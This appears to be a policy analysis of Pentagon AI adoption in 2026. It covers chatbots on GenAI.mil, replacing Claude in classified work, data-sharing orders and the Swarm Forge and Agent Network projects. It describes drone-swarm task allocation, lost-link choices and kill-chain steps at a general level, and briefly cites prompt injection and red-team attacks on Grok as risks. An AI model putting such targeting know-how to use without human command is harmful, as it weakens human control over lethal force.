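The Pentagon was already using Grok in Maven, its targeting software, as Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, had told a court in June. Vincent's account of Michael's September remarks also includes Maven in the move of classified work away from Claude. Grok was therefore available in targeting software more than two months before it reached GenAI.mil, so the delay on that unclassified site is not evidence that the Pentagon considered Grok too risky for classified work.

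### What opened on 31 August

Both new products let staff save projects and reuse instructions for routine jobs. OpenAI calls these reusable instructions custom GPTs, and SpaceX calls them playbooks. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent filling out travel forms as an example of such a job. When it announced ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon said that additional features would be "sequenced over time", so staff did not receive everything in the commercial product at once.

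Both products are limited to IL5, which still covers much of the Pentagon's work. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with how the military uses OpenAI's products, who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. OpenAI has an interest in describing the market this way, but the uses that staff reported for Gemini in December were also mostly paperwork.

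Staff can choose among three chatbots. A defense official told Tucker that Gemini was better for searching and extracting material from particular sources, while ChatGPT was better for text-based work. Lopez suggested that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion". A second model can catch a mistake, particularly in a calculation or a summary of a document that both models can read. When models agree on a disputed fact, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the companies train them on much of the same public text.

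The Pentagon also said that adding Grok was "eliminating vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier. It does reduce that dependence for simple questions, which staff can put to any of the three chatbots. But a logistics office that spends a year building playbooks in Grok may not be able to move them to ChatGPT, and would then have to rebuild and retest them if SpaceX raised its price or the Pentagon dropped Grok. Avoiding this requires a common format for saved work as well as a choice of chatbots.

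### What 1.7 million users means

When it launched Grok, the Pentagon said that GenAI.mil had "already onboarded over 1.7 million unique users" out of more than three million personnel. That is about 57 percent of personnel in less than nine months.

GenAI.mil gained 1.1 million users in its first eight weeks, about 20,000 a day, when Hegseth was telling everyone to log in. Over the next three months it gained only about 2,200 a day and reached 1.3 million by early May. Growth then picked up, and the total was almost 1.7 million by the start of July. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) gave the same rounded figure on 6 July, and the total had barely changed by 31 August. It therefore counts people who used GenAI.mil when Gemini was the only chatbot there, and doesn't measure the popularity of Grok or ChatGPT.

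The Pentagon did not define "onboarded". Like the earlier counts of unique users, the total presumably counts someone who visited once the same as someone who uses the site daily. It also cannot fall when people stop using the site, unless the Pentagon removes their accounts. The number of people active each week would be a much better measure of whether the tool had become part of their work.

By early May, more than 1.3 million people had entered "tens of millions of prompts", according to the Washington Examiner. Even if the total was nearly 100 million, the average would be about 77 prompts per person over 21 weeks, or fewer than four a week. Hegseth had asked staff to use AI every day. A smaller group may have used it heavily, and many people had joined only recently, but the typical user was probably still far from daily use in May.

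Some use is also compulsory. One official told Vincent in September that staff may not bring a product into the official's office unless they have "run it through AI at least once". The official admitted that the tools were not perfect but wanted to force people to learn a new skill. That may work, since people rarely discover what a chatbot is good for without trying it. But someone who pastes in a finished memo and ignores the chatbot's suggestions would look the same in the usage figures as someone who saved an afternoon by using it.

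### What staff could not do

Another official who spoke to Vincent at the same conference warned the Pentagon to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". This official pays for Claude at home and claimed to finish in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems, but did not describe the tasks.

The official complained mostly about how the Pentagon had connected the models, and much less about their quality. GenAI.mil, the official said, had no API, the programming interface that lets other software automatically send material to a model and receive the answer. Suppose an office receives 300 supplier reports a month and wants the delivery dates in a spreadsheet. A programmer with an API can write a short script that sends each report to the model and enters the dates, but without one, someone has to upload the reports through the website and copy out the results, even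 if the model reads every date correctly.

The official also said, "I can't build agents", and could not use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. However, a Navy photograph published with the same article shows the CDAO's GenAI.mil task force in Hawaii on 23 July, training Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents. Access may have differed between offices. The official and the Navy may also have meant different things by "agents", because an assistant with saved instructions can draft a reply within GenAI.mil, whereas the official seems to have wanted software that could work across email and other programs.

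The Pentagon has some reason to open these connections slowly, because prompt injection can do more damage when a model can send email or change files. Keeping the chatbot on its own website limits the benefit as well as the risk. The July 2025 contracts with the four AI companies were supposed to produce agents that took over parts of people's work, but a year later the main product for three million staff was still largely a website for typing questions and uploading documents.

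Training appeared to have improved since December, when several users complained that they had received almost no instruction. Lopez reported that live and recorded courses for all three products were free to staff.

### The agreements for classified networks

The Washington Examiner reported that Claude had been the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network. A reported Grok deal in February showed that the Pentagon was already seeking an alternative. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use services from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in classified settings. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology.

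Of the eight companies, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google make frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly offer the secure clouds where a model has to run. Reflection, a young American company, works on open-weight models, which a customer can download and keep. Nvidia does too, and it also makes the chips.

The agreement completed Google's return to military work after Project Maven. The company accepted classified work on terms that Anthropic had refused, although some Google employees had sided with Anthropic in the court dispute.

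Hegseth had promised in January that the world's leading models would run on "every unclassified and classified network". The May agreements brought that closer, but each model still had to be installed and approved separately on every network, and connected to the software that officers use. By September, public evidence showed that ChatGPT and Grok were being used in Maven, but not that either was running on every classified network.

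### Moving classified work off Claude

Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's technology on 27 February, writing, "We don't need it, we don't want it". The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude inside Maven to fight it.

On 17 March, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On that schedule, the switch could not begin before mid-April, more than six weeks into the war. The Pentagon therefore probably depended on Claude throughout that period, while telling the courts that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

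The Marine Corps did not wait. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs its Project Dynamis, said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude as part of Maven. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, quotes him citing the department's guidance. A service that has not yet built much around a model can give it up easily, but the headquarters running the air campaign would have had to change its tools in the middle of a war.

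Scientific American reported that to replace a model, the Pentagon has to remove each of its connections separately, and the new model must pass strict security reviews before it is installed on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told the magazine that software changes there can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

The magazine also noted that every model fails in its own way. For example, a tool might read intelligence reports and send the place names and coordinates to a map. Its developers have adjusted their instructions until Claude almost always returns the coordinates in the right format and leaves a blank when a report is unclear. Another model might follow the same instructions but guess instead of leaving a blank. The map would look more complete, but some points would be wrong. When the model changes, the developers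 have to rerun their old test cases, and the officers have to learn which new mistakes to expect.

By early June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Grok was already in use in Maven that month. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". His statement and Stanley's March estimate place Maven's switch roughly between mid-April and early July.

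Michael expected to finish by the end of September. Trump's six-month deadline had passed on 27 August, so the Pentagon was late, though not by much for a change of this kind. As of early December, there was no public confirmation that it had moved the remaining tenth.

The 90 percent is also hard to interpret because Michael did not say what he was counting. It could be systems, users or the volume of work. If Maven accounts for most of the volume, the rest might be dozens of small tools that few people use. The rest could equally be the hardest cases, which organizations tend to leave until last.

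For a time, a reconciliation might have made some of this effort unnecessary. Amodei met senior officials at the White House on 17 April, and Trump said soon afterwards that a deal was "possible". Two weeks later Hegseth, without naming Amodei, called him "an ideological lunatic" before a Senate committee. The ruling of 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026) left the exclusion in place just as Michael's deadline arrived.

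### Michael's verdict on the replacements

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said officers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

He is not a neutral judge, because he negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the assessment that it was a risk and oversees the office that chose its replacements. The comparison may also have been uneven. He spoke of newer versions of ChatGPT, but the Pentagon had little reason to update a product it was removing, so officers may have compared a current model with one many months old. That would support Hegseth's wish for rapid updates more than the claim that OpenAI makes better models than Anthropic.

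Grok's speed could be an advantage. An analyst sorting hundreds of messages before a briefing may prefer an adequate answer in two seconds to a slightly better one in 20. Speed also depends on how much computing power the Pentagon gives each model and how long the model reasons before it answers. The version on GenAI.mil has "Fast" and "Expert" modes for this reason, and Michael did not say which settings the officers had compared.

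Michael gave no figures for accuracy. In targeting, a faster model saves little time if an officer then has to check an image and a second source, and skipping the check to keep up is dangerous. Michael's remarks are reasonable evidence that the replacements work well enough for officers to use, but they don't show that the officers now make fewer mistakes.

### A test of the 30-day rule

Hegseth wanted suppliers to make each new model deployable within 30 days of its public release. Grok 4.5 was presumably public by the end of July 2026, since researchers at FAR.AI were attacking it that month. Grok opened on GenAI.mil on 31 August, 31 days after the end of July.

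The military's main AI site did not have Grok 4.5 within 30 days of its release. Neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX has said which version of Grok became available there. If it was Grok 4.5, staff received it at least one day late, or more if SpaceX had released it earlier in July. If it was an older version, they still did not have Grok 4.5.

This is a harsh test for a supplier's first product on the site. The rule also concerns what the CDAO and its suppliers are able to do, and officials may have had Grok 4.5 ready before the launch. The result also does not cover Maven, where Grok was already running and an update might have arrived sooner. The first Grok model released after August would be a fairer test, but outsiders can apply it only if the Pentagon publishes the version number and the date staff received it.

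## Opening military and intelligence data to AI

A chatbot on a military network can draft a memo using only its training, but it needs the military's own records to answer questions about a unit's fuel or an enemy's radar. Hegseth said at Starbase that two decades of operations had given the United States data no other military could match, but that too much of it was "stranded" in separate programs and databases. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," he said, according to Lopez.

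### The orders and the 2021 decrees

In the January memo, Hegseth gave every component until 8 February to send the CDAO a current catalog of its data at all classification levels. A catalog lists the data an office holds, which system stores it and how to get access, but does not contain the data itself. The under secretary for intelligence and security had the same 30-day deadline to give intelligence data "parallel treatment".

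Hegseth also authorized the CDAO to order the release of any Pentagon data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. An office that denies a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to Emil Michael, who can settle the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. As published by the Department of War, these orders apply to the NSA and the other intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, but not to the CIA.

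Hegseth told the CDAO to enforce five "data decrees" that the deputy secretary had issued in May 2021. The Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021) lists them:

- Treat all data as a resource for the whole department.
- Publish it in a shared catalog.
- Give each system an automated interface that outside software can use.
- Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
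- Protect it with good security practices.

The 2021 memo had already given the chief data officer access to all Pentagon data and a role in settling disputes over it. Hegseth added the seven-day rule and explicitly gave the officer the power to direct the release of data to others.

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, consulted almost 100 data leaders for *Building a DoD Data Economy* (2024) and blamed the decrees' failure on "unfocused implementation". The 2021 memo had set dates for reports and plans but not for finishing the catalogs. Many systems in the field had no interface through which other software could request data. Contractors often lost revenue when they opened their systems, and Pentagon programs rarely rewarded them for doing so.

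Caution also held people back. One service member told the board that when airmen proposed an app, security staff would ask what would happen if the Russians got into the database, and the team would go back to pen and paper. Guidance on what to classify was often wrong or missing. In some situations, the Postal Service was still the fastest way to move a large dataset.

A catalog deadline can help correct poor follow-through, but it cannot add an interface to an old system or change a signed contract. Hegseth's separate order on modular architectures should help with systems the Pentagon has not yet bought.

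### One request under the old and new procedures

An Army developer building an AI tool to predict which helicopters will be grounded for lack of parts might need secret readiness records held by another command.

Under the old procedure, she first had to learn that the records existed, often through personal contacts. She then needed approval from the data's owner or steward, who controls access to it. On Advana, the Pentagon's shared data platform, her supervisor must confirm on an access form that she needs the data, and a security manager and the data's owner must sign it. If her tool needs a new feed from the command's system, the two sides are also supposed to sign an agreement on how the data will move and who will correct errors. The DoW inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) describes these steps. If the command refused,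 she could ask the chief data officer to help, but nobody had a deadline.

Under the new procedure, she should find the records in a catalog. If the command denies her request for them, she can ask the CDAO to take it up. She needs the CDAO's support because Hegseth applied the seven-day rule to denials of "CDAO data requests", which, read literally, excludes requests from ordinary developers. If the command refuses the CDAO on 1 March, it has until 8 March to give Michael its reasons.

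Michael and the deputy secretary have no deadline for deciding. The command has no deadline for its first answer either, so it could stall by not replying. Even if the developer wins, she still needs an account and a working connection.

As a more practical remedy, the Army opened the Army Data Operations Center in April, a task force that takes requests for data through a ticketing system and works out how to connect the requester. Its deputy, Chad Nash, said that problems that at first took perhaps two months to solve now take days (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). Nash gave no count of requests, and the center's leaders want the Army to make it permanent. But if he is right, the Army can remove much of the delay without overruling anyone.

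### Searching data, tuning on it and letting suppliers keep it

"Opening data to AI" can mean three things. The helicopter tool could look up an aircraft's records when someone asks about it. Its developer could train the model further on records of thousands of past breakdowns so that it learns their patterns. Or the company that supplies the model could store the records on its own computers.

| | What happens to the data | Can the Pentagon undo it? | Position by early December 2026 |
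|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Software finds relevant records and adds them to the prompt; the model's weights do not change | Yes, by removing the records or the user's access | In use on unclassified and classified systems |
| Tuning | Training on the records changes the weights | Not reliably, except by going back to an earlier copy of the model | Planned for classified data; no public report that it has begun |
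| Retention by the supplier | The company stores records, prompts or answers | Only if the company deletes every copy | Not mentioned in the January memo; full contract terms are not public |

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to unlock its data for "AI exploitation", a phrase broad enough to cover both searching the data and tuning models on it, though he did not specifically authorize or prohibit tuning. His release order lets cleared people use data for a valid purpose. Those people could include a contractor's engineers, but the order does not explicitly allow their company to keep a copy.

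Search is the established method for giving AI access to military and intelligence data. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026) reports that Major General Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency said his team was connecting some older datasets through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to query outside data.

Until this year, models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. A plan reported in March would train military versions of models on such data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and test the approach on unclassified data first, according to The Decoder.

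Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, made part of this official in May. He told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Pentagon would build large computing centers to train models on "national scale classified datasets". Smaller regional centers would tune models for tasks such as understanding local dialects in intercepted communications.

Google and OpenAI have promised not to train their public models on the Pentagon's data. A company could keep that promise and still store conversations or train a separate military model on them, unless its contract forbids this.

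### The risks of combining and releasing data

Records that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when someone combines them. One might show that a battalion has received malaria tablets, another that its members have had their June leave cancelled, and a third that a contractor will deliver fuel to an airfield in West Africa. Together they suggest where the battalion is going and when. A patient analyst could have worked this out, but a model that searches hundreds of systems could do it in seconds for someone who asked a general question. Checking the user's permission for each record would not prevent this, because the user may be allowed to see all three.

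Commercial data has exposed military information before. In January 2018, people noticed that a map of running routes published by the exercise app Strava showed the outlines of American bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

Intelligence reports can also reveal who an informant is without naming them. For example, a report may include a remark that only four people heard. The office that handled the informant would know to remove the remark before sharing the report, but an AI developer who wanted 50,000 reports would not.

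The need-to-know rule is supposed to prevent such exposure. Hegseth can't waive it because it comes from a presidential order, and his phrase "valid purpose" roughly restates it. But he let the CDAO decide whether a purpose is valid, a decision the office holding the data usually made. The CDAO may better understand how data could help another command, but it will often know less about what a record could expose.

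Enforcement of access rules on Advana was already weak. DoW OIG found that the CDAO did not regularly review ordinary accounts, so people who changed jobs could keep their access by logging in at least once every 180 days. Fourteen contractors had special privileges based on expired forms, at least one of which had expired in May 2019. The auditors did not check whether those contractors still needed access. The CDAO says it has since updated its policy on ordinary accounts.

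The Pentagon also holds medical, personnel and family records on millions of Americans. The Privacy Act lets an agency's employees see such records if their duties require it. The Pentagon counts as a single agency under that rule, so the act does little to stop the Army from sharing records with the Navy. Stricter rules, approved by the attorney general, limit how Pentagon intelligence agencies keep and search information about Americans.

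Stanley told Congress that two of the pace-setting projects, Open Arsenal and Project Grant, were breaking down barriers between "Title 10 and Title 50 data", which roughly means data held under military and intelligence laws. Stanley's statement did not mention privacy. Some of the barriers are only incompatible software, but at others someone checks whether the rules allow a transfer. An engineer who removes one of those needs to build the check into the new system.

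### The cost of keeping data apart

Hoarding intelligence can also kill people. In early 2000, the CIA learned that one future September 11 hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not add the two men to the terrorist watchlist until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission later urged agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share".

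Agencies then shared more, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from the military's secret network. The State Department responded by cutting that network off from its cable database, which shows that careless sharing can lead agencies to withhold more data.

The war with Iran gave the Pentagon a more recent reason to connect its systems. Stanley said the CDAO had set up two-way data sharing with GATES, which tracks military air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which manages patient movement. A planner who can see both can match wounded people to aircraft sooner.

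These examples support Hegseth's wish to make it harder to refuse to share data. They give less support to training models on everything, because a watchlist officer or an evacuation planner needs the right record at the right time, which search can provide.

### From Advana to the War Data Platform

Advana began in 2019 as the comptroller's attempt to reconcile incompatible databases for an audit. According to Breaking Defense, it strained under the load because so many other officials adopted it. By May 2025 it held 65.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) from 437 systems. Defense One (2025) reported that CDAO leaders had already decided to separate its urgent military uses from slower business records. The January order to split the program therefore built on existing plans.

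In July 2026, Accenture Federal Services won a five-year order worth up to $821 million to connect the parts of the new War Data Platform, according to *Accenture Federal Services Wins CDAO Task Order for WDP* (Edwards, 2026). On the financial side, for example, Databricks software regularly collects data from 70 important systems, and Palantir's Foundry then traces transactions through them, according to *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026). Jules Hurst, the comptroller, said the Pentagon was copying data from its old systems into the platform because it could not modernize them all in two years.

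Copying is faster than rebuilding, but an AI tool then depends on the copies being complete and current. In September the platform received a clean audit opinion on its financial controls, according to Newsroom America. The inspector general had examined the platform's other data and found no platform-wide checks that it arrived complete and accurate. The CDAO also did not automatically tell the owner of a source system when a transfer failed. If a feed of ammunition stocks stopped on Monday, a model could still report Monday's figures as current on Friday.

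The audit mostly describes Advana before the January reorganization. Auditors found few senior leaders who routinely relied on Advana's non-financial data, but Stanley wants the new platform to be the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. When the audit came out in May, 10 of its 12 recommendations were unresolved. Michael's deputy rejected the advice to sign agreements for all 78 systems that lacked them, saying the CDAO would use agreements only for unusual cases. That would remove paperwork from requests like the helicopter developer's, but it would also eliminate the document that records who must fix a broken feed.

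### Using AI to classify information

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for managing classification. The Pentagon is to begin a small deployment of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, in which designated officials determine that information needs protection. The quoted parts of Feinberg's memo do not make clear whether ACME would be a searchable library of human decisions or software that makes the decisions.

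Better classification labels would help every AI tool that searches military data, because the labels determine what a user may see. Hundreds of officials now make original classification decisions with outdated tools. An Air Force notice in August described frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security agreed that over-classification was a real problem and thought most of the information was not very sensitive.

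But he warned that software could also misclassify information faster, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from many declassified fragments. If ACME processed the whole backlog and got one page in a thousand wrong, it would mislabel 140,000 pages. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

### How far officials think they have to go

The Pentagon has not said how many catalogs it received by 8 February, and Stanley did not mention the catalogs in his May statement. On 2 December, almost 11 months after Hegseth's order, the Marine Corps was still assigning responsibility for its data. It divided the data into 26 domains and told the officers in charge to appoint stewards to make approved datasets easy to find (Harper, 2026, *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship*).

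The Marines also made the War Data Platform and a Navy system their main destinations for data. Anyone connecting another application directly to an original source will need a waiver. This adds the kind of approval step Hegseth wanted to remove, but with good reason, since uncontrolled connections produce inconsistent copies of the data.

CDAO officials have been frank about the state of the data. Andrew Mapes said none of the AI tools would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Stanley told the intelligence summit covered by AFCEA that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go", though he was talking about AI and digital systems in general.

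Outsiders may now find the work harder to follow. In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The office's new website names only Stanley and Mapes, while earlier versions listed other senior officials, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

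## The seven pace-setting projects, from names to working systems

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the Pentagon how quickly it could turn AI into working systems. Swarm Forge, Agent Network and Ender's Foundry are for fighting, Open Arsenal and Project Grant are for intelligence, and GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are for office work. The January memo describes each in a single sentence.

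Hegseth set 9 July 2026 as the deadline for each project's first demonstration by "transition-partner" users, the units that are supposed to take over the finished system. A company demonstrating its own product would not strictly meet that requirement. GenAI.mil had been in use since December. Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told Congress in May that his office had launched all seven projects, and the CDAO had scheduled a Swarm Forge competition for June. Kane and Chaudhry's conclusion that the Pentagon had silently missed the deadline was therefore too sweeping. But there is no public evidence that the intended users of Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal or Project Grant had demonstrated anything by July.

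The memo also promised a single accountable leader for each project, but the Pentagon has not published a list of these leaders. In September the CDAO's website named Andrew Mapes as overseeing all seven projects and listed a deputy for each area: Davey Gibian for warfighting, Rob Malpass for intelligence and David Jin (acting) for office systems. No project has a public budget. Stanley told Congress that the CDAO could now award prototype agreements in as little as 45 days, a process that used to take years, but he gave no dollar amounts for these projects.

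### Swarm Forge: how drones share out the work

In the memo, the Department of War describes Swarm Forge as a competition to find "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities", in which elite units and technology companies work together. So far it has focused mostly on drone swarms. The drones exchange information and adjust to one another, so one person can direct several at once.

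The first demonstration took place at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed the memo. Troops launched four small drones, some carrying plastic explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). A lead drone guided the other three, and the targets exploded at almost the same time. A defense official said a single operator had commanded the attack, but did not say whether the attack used AI.

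Auterion, whose software appears to have coordinated the drones, said the strike took place on 13 January and was the first of its kind in the world, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The Pentagon claimed only that it was the first armed swarm on American soil. Israel had reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021.

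If one drone leads a swarm, an enemy may stop the whole attack by shooting down or jamming that drone. In March the CDAO therefore asked companies for decentralized control, in which the drones assign the roles among themselves.

Their software then has to decide which drone goes where. With two drones and two targets, the flight times might be:

| | To the radar | To the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
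| Drone B | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |

If each drone flew to its nearest target, both would hit the radar. If A took the radar because it was closer, B would reach the truck five minutes after the first explosion warned the driver. The best plan is to send A to the truck and B to the radar, so both arrive after three minutes.

Ten drones can be assigned to ten targets, one each, in 3,628,800 ways, so software needs a quicker method than checking them all. A common one works like an auction. Each drone calculates how well it could handle each target, given its position, battery and warhead, and broadcasts the result as a bid. The best bidder gets the target, and the drones bid again when the situation changes.

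### When the radio links fail

Drones in a swarm usually send one another short status messages. If one goes silent, the others can auction its job again, but they can't tell whether it has crashed or only lost its radio. Two drones may strike the same target if the silent one is still flying, but waiting to find out may let the target escape. Designers must decide in advance how long the swarm waits and whether a drone that has lost contact carries out its last order, circles or flies home. This choice also affects human control, because a drone that can't receive its operator's order to cancel a strike may carry it out anyway.

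Companies have tried several ways to keep a swarm connected. In a test in Oklahoma, Shield AI used one aircraft as a radio relay for several smaller drones, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported that a defensive "wall" of its drones still worked after two temporarily lost contact. Both companies were describing their own products, and an enemy would have good reason to attack a relay.

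The CDAO also wanted drones that can navigate without GPS, which is easy to jam. A drone can compare its camera images with stored ones, or work out its position from its own movements, although small errors then build up during the flight.

Ukraine already uses simpler swarms in combat. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes squads of drones that decide among themselves which attacks first and when, after a person has chosen the target. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times.

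### How the competitions run

The CDAO opened the main Swarm Forge competition on 16 March. The CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) gave companies until 17 April to send a five-page paper and a one-page chart. The CDAO would invite the best applicants to a quarterly field test called a Crucible. There, each team had to fly at least four small drones at once with poor or no communications. Its software had to control drones from several manufacturers, so that the military would not depend on one company for the whole swarm.

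The main tasks were reconnaissance and "Find, Fix, Finish", which means spotting a target, pinpointing its location and attacking it. The CDAO also invited ideas for defending against drones, relaying communications and deceiving an enemy. It wanted each successful design to become a "swarm package" of drones, software and tactics, ready to hand to a unit within 90 days.

Swarms were to need "minimal operator intervention" while staying under "meaningful human command", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). Both are possible if a person chooses the targets and the drones work out the rest. A requirement for "in-field learning" is harder to reconcile with careful testing, because it would allow changes during a mission to the software's confidence threshold for labeling an object a target. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 percent might reveal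 more camouflaged tanks but also mislabel more tractors as targets, and a test at 90 percent would not show how many more.

*DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the CDAO received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies for Crucible 2, scheduled for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding. The companies included Anduril, Helsing, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Shield AI. U.S. Special Operations Command helped organize the event. Some of the companies were only going to observe, but the CDAO planned to give all of them contracts for further work.

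The Pentagon has not published the results or the value of the contracts. Lockheed Martin says its software succeeded there in both attack and defense, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so. If the January strike counted as the first Crucible, as the numbering suggests, more than five months passed before the second. There is no public evidence of a third, or of any unit receiving a swarm package. If the 90 days ran from the end of the June event, they expired on 24 September.

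### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon had been trying to acquire cheap drones in large numbers for more than two years before Swarm Forge. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the plan faced immense technical and staffing challenges. *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025), published six days before President Trump's second inauguration, described the program's survival as uncertain. Replicator reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline.

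The new administration moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which helped the CDAO test Swarm Forge. It also started three efforts that are easy to confuse:

- **Drone Dominance** buys drones. The Department of War plans to spend $1 billion on more than 200,000 of them by 2027, or less than $5,000 each on average. After the second competition, in September, it planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.
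- **Orchestrator** is software for giving orders to a swarm by voice or text. The Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for it in January, as reported in Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). NextGen Defense says it must control drones in the air, on land and at sea. SpaceX and xAI entered this contest in February.
- **Swarm Forge** tests how drones from different makers cooperate, and the tactics for using them.

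The three could fit together well, but Orchestrator overlaps with Swarm Forge because it must also coordinate a mixed fleet. The CDAO admitted in March that the United States lacked the inventory and the doctrine for large robotic forces. Drone Dominance addresses only the inventory.

Leadership of the Pentagon's work on Swarm Forge has also passed to Task Force Easy, a new team for small drones and ground robots, according to *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026). Colonel Michael Penn presented the team in October, saying "We don't outpace our enemy" in adapting new technology. By then, the autonomous warfare group that his team originally worked under had become a joint task force reporting to a new drone procurement chief.

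On 30 September Hegseth proposed a larger reorganization, an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Owen West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to set it up. On 30 November he and his deputy issued a schedule, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They are to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027.

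Vincent says a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The command could supply the doctrine and training that Swarm Forge lacks. But drone work has already passed through several organizations since 2023, and each transfer takes time that Hegseth says the military doesn't have.

### Agent Network: from detection to strike

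The memo describes Agent Network as covering AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to attacking it and checking the result. Mapes described the project as putting agents inside command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network.

The Pentagon publicly launched Agent Network in June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The CDAO leads the project with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir provides the underlying command software, and Lumbra, a newer company run by veterans, the software for coordinating agents. The announcement gives no contract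 values.

The Pentagon has not published a step-by-step division of labor between agents and people. For a mobile missile launcher, a likely one would be:

1. **Find.** An agent notices a radio signal and a satellite image that both suggest a launcher.
2. **Fix and track.** It checks other sensors for the exact position and recommends sending a drone to watch.
3. **Prepare options.** Agents look up nearby aircraft and weapons, check for protected buildings and draft two or three ways to attack.
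4. **Decide.** A commander chooses an option, asks for more evidence or rejects them all.
5. **Attack.** A unit carries out the order.
6. **Assess.** Analysts, perhaps with an agent's help, compare images from before and after.

The official announcement describes the scanning in step 1 and the options in step 3. MeriTalk adds that agents will recommend courses of action and speed up coordination that staff now do by hand. The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which leaves the decision in step 4 to a person.

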